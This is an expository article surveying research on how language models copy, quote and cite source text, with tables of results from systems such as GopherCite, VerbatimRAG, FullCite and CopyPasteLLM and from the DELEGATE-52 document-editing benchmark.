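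Models also copy less exactly when the prompt doesn't require exact wording. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that drafts education plans from interviews and quotes the parents' concerns. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parents' own words but apparently did not say that the quotations had to be exact. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations were exact, or 59.4% if punctuation is ignored. DeepSeek V3.2 quoted exactly 95.0% of the time, although it did worse than GPT-5.4 on the veterinary excerpts. The comparison covers just ten interviews, but it suggests that some models tidy a person's words even when asked for that person's own words.

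The strongest models now make few copying errors in short quotations when told to use the exact wording, and a simple text search can catch the rest. Neither the clinical nor the veterinary study tested long clauses, where a model has many more chances to make an error.

### Losing the place in repetitive text

Even strong models fail to copy long, repetitive text accurately. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues asked five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to copy strings made of two symbols and lists of up to 500 numbers. Every model failed on a substantial share of these tests. Accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs, although they were far shorter than the models' input limits.

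Models can miscopy text when they lose their place in the source. A model can keep its place by counting, so that the 300th token of the copy comes from the 300th token of the source. Counting always works, but the distance back to the right token depends on the length of the string, and the usual way of encoding position in a language model represents fixed distances more easily. A model can also find where the last few tokens occurred in the source and copy whatever came next. This works well for ordinary prose, where a run of several words rarely occurs twice. In repetitive text, the same run appears in many places, and the model can jump to the wrong one.

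Wen and colleagues think that models use a mixture of the two methods. To test this, they repeated a short block of symbols until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then changed some symbols at random. The more blocks survived unchanged, the less accurately all three models in this test copied the string. A small model that the researchers trained themselves also showed traces of both methods.

They also found a partial remedy, which is to give each token a row and a column, as in a spreadsheet. If the copy starts on a new line, each token to be copied is in a fixed column of an earlier row, however long the string is. After fine-tuning on shorter strings, a model with this change copied 92% of the strings in a test at about 4,000 tokens, while an otherwise identical model with the usual position encoding copied none.

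Wen and colleagues deliberately chose strings that were hard to copy, and they turned reasoning off or set it low for three of the five models, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday documents. But contracts, server logs and tables of measurements can also contain long stretches of repetition. A model that retypes such a document at every edit has to keep track of its position in the repeated text each time.

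A model can also skip sentences when copying ordinary speech. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) asked GPT-5 for the last three sentences of a speech in Congress about police officers who died after the attack on the Capitol. GPT-5 returned two consecutive sentences from earlier in the passage and then the final one, skipping the two in between. Every sentence was exact, but the omission changed what the last one appeared to mean. It begins "That is not happening", and in the speech "that" refers to a plaque honouring the officers, which GPT-5 had left out. In GPT-5's version, "that" seems to refer to the families' wish for recognition. This is a single example, and GPT-5 completed the task more than 90% of the time. Checking each sentence separately would have missed the error, but searching for all three as one continuous string would have caught it.

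## GopherCite: answers backed by an exact quotation

Copying a passage accurately is of little use if it is the wrong passage. GopherCite, which DeepMind presented in March 2022, treated copying a passage and choosing it as separate problems. The system searched the web, wrote a short answer freely and supported it with a quotation from one of the pages. Software kept the quotation exact, and the model learned from human judgements which quotations support an answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built the system on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022).

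*GopherCite* (2022), the researchers' announcement of the system, compares it with Gopher alone. Asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but it made up 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted Wikipedia on the games of 1932 and 1980.

### The answer comes before the evidence

GopherCite writes the answer, the page title and the quotation as a single string, a format that Menick and colleagues call "inline evidence". Markers show software where each part starts and ends. This is its answer about the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo, with most of the quotation left out:

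```
%<A Great Dane dog.>%(Scooby-Doo)%[... their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo.]%
```

A language model writes from left to right, so the order of the parts matters. If $a$ is the answer, $e$ the evidence, $q$ the question and $c$ the text from the search, the probability of the whole string is

$$p(a, e \mid q, c) = p(a \mid q, c)\; p(e \mid a, q, c).$$

The first factor does not contain $e$ because the model writes "A Great Dane dog" before the quotation, and then writes a quotation to go with it. This order lets developers score an answer without its evidence, or give the model a claim and have it write only the quotation. But it also means that the written quotation cannot have caused the answer. The page it comes from might have, since $c$ appears in both factors. Or the model may have produced the answer from its training and then found a passage to match. Menick and colleagues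 do not try to rule this out.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), host Daniel Filan objected that such training seems to teach a model to make up convincing evidence. Irving, who worked on GopherCite, replied that the model has at least read the document before it answers, which mostly concedes Filan's point. Irving saw finding out where an answer really came from as a job for research on models' internal workings. Irving also thought one quotation was not enough, and wanted later systems to give several and let an opponent respond with others.

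Later experiments suggest the worry is justified, although they tested small models that cite passages by number instead of quoting them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the same question again. One answer named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, between 9% and 15% of citations moved this way. Matching words can therefore lead a model to cite a passage. But the altered passage now contained part of the answer, and the result does not prove that the model had ignored the article it first cited.

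Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that relies on the passages should give the false date, so an answer with the original date must come from memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers came from memory. The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For one model, it rose from 4.6% when the date moved by a few years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. The four larger models still attached citations to at least 89% of the answers that came from memory.

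A required quotation would have exposed these answers, because none of the passages still contained the original date. But when a passage agrees with the model's memory, the quotation looks the same whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. A reader can still use the quotation to check the answer, but not to tell how the model reached it.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* offers a possible explanation, based on the internal workings of one model with eight billion parameters. Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. Its internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences.

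### How software keeps the quotation exact

After a first round of training on examples of the format, the largest Gopher model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. Constrained decoding prevents the remaining errors. Software tracks which part of the output the model is writing. It allows any token in the answer, but in the title it allows only the title of a page in the input, and in the quotation it allows only tokens that begin, continue or end an excerpt from the source.

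A current version of this method is CHyD, from Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Let $S$ be the tokens the model has quoted so far, and let $F$ be the set of tokens that come directly after $S$ somewhere in the retrieved passages. Before the model picks its next token, software changes the score $l(v)$ of each token $v$ to

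$$l'(v) = \begin{cases} l(v) & \text{if } v \text{ is in } F \text{ or closes the quotation,} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A score of $-\infty$ gives a token zero probability. If the model has quoted "their talking Great" and those words occur only once in the passages, it can only write "Dane" or close the quotation, even if "dog" originally had the highest score. But it can still end a quotation too early, as with the kidney dose in the Corvexin leaflet.

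GopherCite's rule also lets the model start a new excerpt within a quotation, and some of the examples first used to show Gopher the format join excerpts with an ellipsis. One of them joins the heading "Mainland Europe" to a later line that gives Punta de Tarifa in Spain as the southernmost point. The same page lists a cape on a Greek island as the southernmost point if islands are included, so the quotation is right only because that heading belongs with that line. Checking each excerpt separately would not show that the two belong together.

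Signé and colleagues designed CHyD for work such as aircraft maintenance, where mechanics have to follow approved manuals exactly. With earlier methods, which let models write out quotations themselves, the share of exact quotations fell below 40% in technical subjects. With CHyD's constraint, almost all were exact, though the text was somewhat less fluent. The evidence for aviation is indirect, since the test questions came from a general reading-comprehension data set rather than maintenance manuals. The guarantee also covers only the text between the markers, so the model can still get a limit or a setting wrong in its free text.

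### Teaching a model what counts as support

Software cannot tell whether an exact quotation is relevant, so Menick and colleagues paid people to judge that. Raters saw a question and two answers, each with a page title and a quotation. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply in a conversation, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the one they preferred.

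An answer can pass one of the two tests, plausibility and support, and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. The quotation supported this, but the answer was not plausible because it didn't explain why. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a description of it as a Roman Catholic church in the town. This answer was plausible but unsupported, because the quotation included nothing about fame.

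The researchers used these judgements in three stages of training:

1. They prompted Gopher to write tens of thousands of answers in the new format, then trained it on about 5,000 that raters had found both plausible and supported.
2. They trained a smaller model, the reward model, on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. They used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores, with a penalty for faults such as an empty or very short quotation.

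They repeated the cycle several times, each time with new ratings of the latest models' answers.

To answer a new question, GopherCite sends it to Google Search and writes many candidate answers, each based on text from one of the top results. The reward model scores the candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the highest score is below a chosen threshold, the system replies "I don't know" instead.

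The reward model gets the same information as the raters, which does not include the rest of the page. This keeps the task quick, but if the next sentence on the page reverses the meaning of the quotation, neither the raters nor the reward model can detect it, and training may reward the misleading quotation.

### How good the answers were

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 requests for explanations from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

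| Plausible and supported (%) | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| One answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Best of 16 or 64 answers, before reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Best of 16 or 64 answers, after reinforcement learning | 74.8 | 66.9 |

The best results were 80% on Natural Questions and 67% on ELI5, with a margin of error of six or seven points. Picking the best of many candidates helped more than reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning seemed to lower the score when the system could choose among candidates, perhaps because it made the candidates too similar.

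Declining to answer the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores also raised GopherCite's share of good answers, to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. Human annotators' reference answers scored 83.5% on Natural Questions, but they covered every question, so the comparison does not show that GopherCite did better than people.

The announcement describes the good answers as correct, but the ratings don't establish that. Raters had instructions not to look anything up and to assume that Wikipedia is always right. When Filan asked on AXRP how many supported answers were true, Irving said the team had no good estimate but thought false ones were quite rare.

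Gopher and these scores are long out of date. The strongest current models can quote short passages almost perfectly without any constraint, but the question of what an exact quotation proves is still relevant.

### Exact quotations for false answers

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat misconceptions or treat fiction as fact. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. The researchers then had the same answers judged for truth, without the quotations and next to a list of correct and incorrect answers, and only 22.4% were rated truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers were plausible and supported but not rated truthful.

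Quotations did not make the answers noticeably more truthful. Gopher without quotations was truthful more often than GopherCite, at 31.0%, partly because it avoided more questions, and a reply such as "no comment" counts as truthful. When an answer also had to be informative, the two systems were almost level, at 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher.

GopherCite sometimes failed even when its quotation was exact and raters marked its answer as supported. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

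The format encourages such mistakes. Hardly anyone writes a page to explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote has little to support the true answer. When asked how much of their brain people use, however, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because it could quote an article debunking the myth that 90% goes unused. Menick and colleagues suggest letting a model argue from common sense, or ask whether the user wants the literal truth or the advertisement's claim.

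An exact quotation can therefore be irrelevant, false or misleading out of context. Even a true quotation can give the wrong impression, and Menick and colleagues give the example of one from a study that other researchers have failed to replicate. They propose a second model that looks for quotations against the claim, which might catch this. Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. To show that no US president was an AI researcher, a system would have to check every president's career.

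### The right document but the wrong passage

A more recent system, FullCite, prompts a model to follow each claim with a document number and an exact excerpt from that document. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested three versions on two small open models. The first relies on the prompt alone, the second uses constrained decoding, and the third uses software to replace the excerpt the model types with the most similar passage in the cited document.

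The repair step can fix a nearly correct quotation. In one case, the source had "culturally responsible learning environments" and the model wrote "responsive". The repair step found the source sentence and restored its wording, whereas constrained decoding would have rejected the excerpt at that word and made the model start again.

The table compares how well each version found the right documents and the right passages. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when the model misses correct material or cites wrong material. The passage score measures overlap with a reference excerpt.

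| Document score / passage score | ASQA (general) | BioASQ (biomedical) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, constrained | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, repaired | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompt only | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, constrained | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |
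| Gemma-3-12B, repaired | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |

The document score is higher in all 18 pairs, and at least twice as high in half of them. Constrained decoding and repair usually improved the passage score, partly because they made the models cite more often. But these methods lowered it for Gemma on the biomedical questions, where copying the exact wording did not help the model find the right passage. The models also cited earlier documents more often. With only a prompt, 81.8% of their citations on BioASQ pointed to the first two of the five documents.

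Strict rules also led to more refusals. If the model fails to produce a valid citation after three retries, FullCite replies that it cannot answer from the documents. With constrained decoding, this happened on 56.6% of the ASQA questions, compared with 0.2% when the models had only a prompt.

The gap between documents and passages is probably smaller than it appears from these scores. A document may contain several good passages, but an excerpt scores poorly if it differs from the reference. For two of the three data sets, another language model picked the reference excerpts and the researchers then reviewed them by hand. Both tested models are also far weaker than the best available.

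But the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues showed that stronger models also attach exact quotes that support only part of a claim. For some models, this happened more often with longer claims. Among claims with at least one exact quote, GPT-5.4 mini fully supported 77.2% of those under 25 words, but only 51.5% of those with 35 words or more. For GPT-5 mini, the share barely changed, from 80.9% to 79.0%.

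## Answers assembled from retrieved passages

GopherCite and FullCite keep the words inside a quotation exact, but the model still writes the answer around it. A RAG system can copy much more. In VerbatimRAG, a model picks out passages and software pastes them into the answer, so the model writes very little of it, though the system can still return the wrong passages. CopyPasteLLM writes its own answers, but its developers trained it to favor the source's words, partly using documents that were deliberately false.

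### Selecting passages instead of writing

Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used VerbatimRAG to answer clinicians' questions from patients' hospital notes. The full system works in four steps:

1. A search finds passages related to the question.
2. An extractor marks the parts of each passage that help to answer it.
3. A language model drafts a template, such as an introductory line with slots below it.
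4. Software copies the marked text into the slots and adds references to the source.

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the system to the ACL Anthology, a public library of more than 120,000 papers on computational linguistics, and focused mainly on the extractor. They had a language model write short search queries. For 20 of these, they took the five highest-ranked passages and marked by hand the text that answered the query. Of the 100 passages, 47 contained relevant text, in 78 separate stretches.

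One query was about when a parsing algorithm treats two sequences as equivalent. The researchers marked a single 92-character sentence in one passage of about 4,700 characters, and three quarters of the text in another. The results did not include the paper that the query came from, so no extractor could have found that paper's answer.

Recski and colleagues scored extractors by the words each one returned. Precision (P) is the share of returned words that the researchers had marked, and recall (R) is the share of marked words that the extractor returned. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

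| Extractor (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 150 million parameters | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, told to select broadly | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, told to select broadly | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

The small classifier scored higher than Qwen, even though it was trained on about 21,000 query-passage pairs that Qwen had labelled. Its main advantage was that it more often returned nothing, doing so for 60 of the 100 passages, compared with 35 for Mistral.

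The lead of about five points over GLM-5 is weak evidence, because it comes from only 20 queries. Recski and colleagues marked the passages themselves and did not measure how well they agreed. They also chose the classifier's cut-off, the probability above which it returns a word, by comparing scores on the same 100 pairs, which probably inflates the result.

### What "hallucination-free" leaves out

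*ACL-Verbatim* has "hallucination-free question answering" in its title, and the project's home page, KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, makes a similar claim. The claim is true of the pasted passages, because software copies them and no model can add a word. But about a third of the words the best extractor returned were not ones the researchers had marked, and it missed more than half of the marked words. Of the 78 marked stretches, it returned 28 whole and less than half of each of 45 others. A reader would see only text copied from the source, with no sign that an exception or a second condition was missing.

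The results on hospital notes were similar. Only 48% of the sentences VerbatimRAG cited were ones annotators considered essential, and it missed 43% of the essential sentences.

The template can also give an exact sentence a false meaning. Kovács and colleagues print an answer that begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences from a patient's notes. One mentions a ruptured aneurysm, the reason for the operation. Another reports that the wound was healing well, which was true but cannot have been a reason to operate. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that a template can introduce such errors and recommend checking the template separately.

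The task also limited answers to 75 words, so a model had to shorten the longer ones, which were then no longer purely verbatim. Shortening helped here because the new version moved the wound sentence to a "See also" reference.

An exact copy will also lack anything missing from the file it comes from. When Recski and colleagues converted the papers from PDF, the software replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders, so a copied sentence can introduce a formula that is no longer there.

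*Evaluating Extraction-Based RAG* (Kunerth, 2026), a university thesis, compared VerbatimRAG with systems that write their own answers, using questions that need long replies. VerbatimRAG's answers were more faithful to the source and more concise than those of a strong generative system, but less complete and less coherent. This fits the low usefulness ratings readers gave bare excerpts. VerbatimRAG matched the best specially trained system when it was given the right passage. When it had to search, it did slightly worse than the best generative system, because it could not make up for a failed search by writing a better answer.

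### Stored text in commercial products

Anthropic's Citations feature attaches stored sentences to a model's claims. In May 2026, Anthropic guaranteed in the feature's documentation that every citation points to text that exists in a document, but a claim can still lack a citation. Anthropic recommends that developers who extract values from a document check that each field has both a value and a citation, since it guarantees neither.

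The size of the stored unit also affects what a quotation leaves out. By default, Citations cannot cite less than a sentence, so quoting the usual dose from the Corvexin leaflet would also include the lower dose for kidney disease, because both are in the same sentence. If the exception were in the next sentence, the model could leave it out. Developers can prevent this by defining their own units, such as a block containing a dose and all its exceptions.

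Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most systems that developers had built themselves. It also quoted a customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to zero. The announcement gives few details of how either company measured these results.

Microsoft's search service for businesses can return a passage without adding any generated claims. Microsoft's *Return a semantic answer in Azure AI Search* describes an answer as verbatim text that a reading-comprehension model has found in the customer's documents. According to *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search*, the service returns no answer if the results contain nothing that reads like one. This may be better than returning a fluent guess when someone is searching a contract or a safety manual.

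### Copying as a repair

Software can also insert source text after a model has written its answer. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 916 answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported content. Software split the answers into 7,926 claims, and a language model found too little support for 3,014 of them in the source. The researchers then compared three repairs:

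- **Delete** the claim.
- **Copy** the source fragment that shares the most words with the claim, or delete the claim if the fragment fails a check.
- **Rewrite** the claim, or try copying and then deletion if the new version fails the check.

Copying worked well for a set of computer instructions. The answer told the user to find the "Default browser section", and the copied sentence restored the correct name, "Web browser section". Copying failed in a restaurant description, where the software replaced the claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements" with "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The check tests whether the source supports the new text, but not whether the new text is about the same thing as the old text.

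The last two columns show the share of answers in which each of two model judges still found unsupported content.

| Repair | Claims kept | Faulty according to Qwen | Faulty according to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Copy | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Copying came between deletion and rewriting on both measures. Only 766 of the 3,014 claims had a source fragment that passed the check, so copying was often impossible. The menu sentence counts as a kept claim, so the first column does not measure quality. A low hallucination score does not guarantee a good answer either, because, as Mulakkayala and colleagues point out, a system can always lower its score by deleting more of the answer.

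The ranking of the repairs is more reliable than the percentages. Human annotators had found no unsupported content in 176 of the flagged answers, but Qwen found some in 74% of these and Llama in 78%, and the system edited 83.5% of them. Nobody rated the repaired answers for usefulness, so the study cannot show which repair readers would prefer.

### Measuring how much an answer copies

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, wanted models to copy more as they write, instead of repairing the answer later. They measured copying with two quantities from earlier research on news summaries. If $A$ is the answer, $|A|$ its length in tokens, and $f$ a run of tokens that also appears in the source, then

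$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of the answer's tokens that are copied from the source. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of the copied runs, divided by the answer's length, so long runs raise it more than short ones. Suppose the only copied text in a 20-token answer is one run of 8 tokens and another of 4. The answer's coverage is (8 + 4)/20 = 0.6, and its density is (64 + 16)/20 = 4.0. If the 12 copied tokens were scattered singly through the answer, coverage would still be 0.6, but density would fall to 0.6.

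Single words count as copied runs, so an ordinary answer scores well above zero. When Long and colleagues told a small Llama model to answer strictly from a passage, the median coverage was 0.55 and the median density was 2.7.

Coverage and density don't measure whether an answer is true or supported by its source. The sentence "Adults with kidney disease take 10 mg" consists entirely of words from the Corvexin leaflet, copied in one run of five words and one of two. If each word or number counts as one token and capitalization is ignored, its coverage is 1.0 and its density is about 4.1. But the sentence gives these patients twice the dose that the leaflet does.

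Long and colleagues began their case for copying with RAGTruth, a collection of annotated answers that Mulakkayala and colleagues also used. Across 839 questions, the models that copied more tended to produce fewer hallucinated words. But the comparison covers only six models, which differ in many other ways, so copying may not be the cause. A more capable model might both copy more and make fewer mistakes.

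### Three ways to prompt for copying

Long and colleagues then wrote three prompting methods that make a model copy more.

CP-Order has the model select relevant sentences from the passage and put them in a sensible order without adding anything. CP-Link also lets the model add linking sentences of up to 15 words.

CP-Refine lets the model write more freely. One prompt is used to generate an answer and another to review it and request changes, for up to five rounds. The process stops early if the answer reaches 0.99 on a score that combines coverage and density. The 20-token example would score about 0.71. To reach 0.99, at least 98% of an answer's tokens must overlap with the source, mostly in runs of several words.

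The table averages results over three data sets. "Support" is the mean of two automatic checks of the answer against the passage. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicts the wording, so a lower figure suggests smoother text.

| Support / perplexity | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer strictly from the passage | 77.6 / 26.8 | 71.9 / 42.6 |
| Answer with citations | 60.5 / 18.8 | 74.6 / 31.3 |
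| CP-Order | 87.7 / 47.3 | 91.0 / 40.3 |
| CP-Link | 89.3 / 52.8 | 80.5 / 32.8 |
| CP-Refine | 87.3 / 21.0 | 88.9 / 26.1 |

CP-Refine kept most of the gain in support and read more smoothly than the other two. CP-Link's linking sentences risked making false connections between separate facts. When a model judge compared DeepSeek's answers for this fault, CP-Link did worst on all three data sets. VerbatimRAG's wound sentence had the same fault, because it connected correct facts wrongly.

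The high support scores are partly a result of the method, because an answer copied from a passage will usually pass a check against that passage, whether or not it answers the question well.

### Training a preference for copying

CopyPasteLLM is a set of small models trained with direct preference optimisation on answers from these prompts. Long and colleagues started with 365 questions, each paired with a passage. DeepSeek-V3 wrote six answers to every question, three with the copying prompts and three with ordinary ones. Software discarded answers that scored badly for support, copying, relevance or fluency, and a model judge ranked the rest. The best copying answer became the preferred one in about five preference pairs per question, or roughly 1,800 pairs in total.

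When a data set included an answer key, the researchers added the correct answer to the end of the preferred text and wrong answers to the other copied texts, so the model learned which conclusion to reach as well as which style to use. Without this step, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Training without any copied answers also gave worse results.

The main test was FaithEval, whose questions come with passages altered to support a false answer. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the passage. ConFiQA, another data set, also contains false passages. Its harder questions require several reasoning steps, with a false fact in one or all of them. The table gives accuracy for models built on Llama-3-8B.

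| Accuracy (%) | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one step | ConFiQA, one false step of several | ConFiQA, all steps false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 67.1 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 37.3 |
| ParamMute | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Context-DPO | 80.2 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| CopyPasteLLM | 92.8 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.8 |

CopyPasteLLM's lead on FaithEval looks less surprising given that 241 of its 365 training questions came from that benchmark. Long and colleagues removed these questions from the test, but the remaining 759 were of the same kind. Context-DPO was trained on ConFiQA and beat CopyPasteLLM there, so each method did better on data like its training data. Still, CopyPasteLLM clearly beat ParamMute on ConFiQA, which neither had trained on, so its training carried over to new material.

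CopyPasteLLM also helped when the passages were true. Across three small models, it raised average accuracy on biomedical questions and unaltered ConFiQA passages from 90.3% to 95.7%. The benefit depended on clear evidence. On biomedical questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, the Llama-3 model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the experts had first disagreed, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and a newer Llama model did slightly worse with CopyPasteLLM than without it.

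### When the document is false

FaithEval rewards a model for giving an answer that is false about the world. Larger models often do badly on it. Llama-3.1 scored 68.5% with 8 billion parameters but 55.2% with 70 billion, and GPT-4o scored 47.5%. Long and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, and they treat this as a failure to follow the context. It could equally mean that these models recognised a false statement and refused to repeat it. The score cannot distinguish the two. (These are models from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 73.9%, did better than most of the small ones.)

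A model should follow the document when the question is about the document. A lawyer who asks what a contract requires wants the terms of that contract, not the usual terms, and a reader who asks what happens in a novel wants the novel's account, even where it departs from fact. FaithEval's questions are arguably of this kind, because the prompt includes the instruction to answer "based on the above context".

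A model is right to follow a retrieved document over its own memory when the document reflects a change made after the model was trained. Suppose that the correct dose of Corvexin fell from 10 mg to 5 mg after training ended. A current leaflet would contradict the model's memory and be right. But a leaflet with a misprint could also contradict its memory, so the model needs other evidence to decide which is wrong, such as the date, the publisher or a second source.

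Models defer too much to a document when someone asks about the world and the model presents the document's error as fact. If a patient asks what dose to take, a good answer would report the leaflet's dose and point out the conflict. FaithEval doesn't allow such an answer because the model must reply with a single letter. Long and colleagues added an "unknown" option to the ConFiQA questions, but choosing it when the passage is false still counts as wrong.

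Long and colleagues show that CopyPasteLLM follows passages more consistently, but not that it can tell which ones are trustworthy. The tests with true passages cannot show this, because a model that accepted every passage would score perfectly on both the true and the false ones. The model judges could not check it either, because their prompt instructed them to assume that the passage was "absolutely correct".

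CopyPasteLLM may even have become worse at noticing errors. Long and colleagues found that training barely changed the model's internal states for words from the passage, but considerably shifted those for words it would have used without a passage. They conclude that training lowered the model's confidence in its own knowledge more than it improved its use of the passage. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from two-dimensional plots of complex internal states. But if they are right, the training suppressed the knowledge a model needs to question a false document. Long and colleagues warn that the method can reproduce incorrect sources word for word, and they recommend human oversight.

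The opposite kind of training has a drawback too. In work presented in 2025 and cited by Long and colleagues, Bi and colleagues found that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to the documents it receives.

Some models already check a document against what they learned in training, at least slightly. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, one model answered from memory more often when the false date was less plausible, though still only in a minority of cases. Implausibility is also a poor guide to the most dangerous errors, because an outdated dose usually looks reasonable.

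Developers using Anthropic's Citations feature can add information about a document in a separate field, which the model reads but cannot quote. In Anthropic's example, the field contains "This is a trustworthy document." A date, or a note that a newer edition exists, would be more useful. A fair test of whether models use such information would include both outdated documents and genuine corrections, and would give models credit for reporting a conflict.

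## Editing a document without rewriting it

When someone asks a model to edit their own file, that file is the authority, unlike a leaflet retrieved by a search, which may be out of date. The model should leave unchanged everything they did not ask it to change. Many systems risk unwanted changes by having the model write out the whole file again. When asked to change one date, the model could then alter any other line.

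In April 2026, Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52, a test of how much of a document survives a long series of edits. It covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports that even the best model tested damaged documents of most kinds.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

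Researchers usually score an edit by comparing it with a correct version, which an expert has to prepare for each task. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its reverse. One of their documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first has to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session, it has to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. If the model drops a payment during the split, it cannot restore that payment during the merge because it no longer has the original ledger.

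A full run consists of ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and each round trip starts from the result of the last one. The tasks vary, so the next might convert the ledger's amounts to euros and back. Most documents have fewer than ten tasks, which then repeat in a new order. If $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k$ interactions, the reconstruction score is

$$\text{RS@}k = 100 \times \text{sim}(s,\, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

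where sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1.

Comparing the raw text would penalise harmless changes and barely register some serious ones. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a program for each kind of document that extracts and compares the contents. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. GPT 5.4 was a poor substitute for these programs. When it judged versions of roughly the original length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

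### How the losses build up

The researchers tested 19 models on 310 sets of files. Each set contained a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and related files the model did not need. The table shows five of the models, and its last column gives the score each would have reached if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

| Reconstruction score | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate |
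|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

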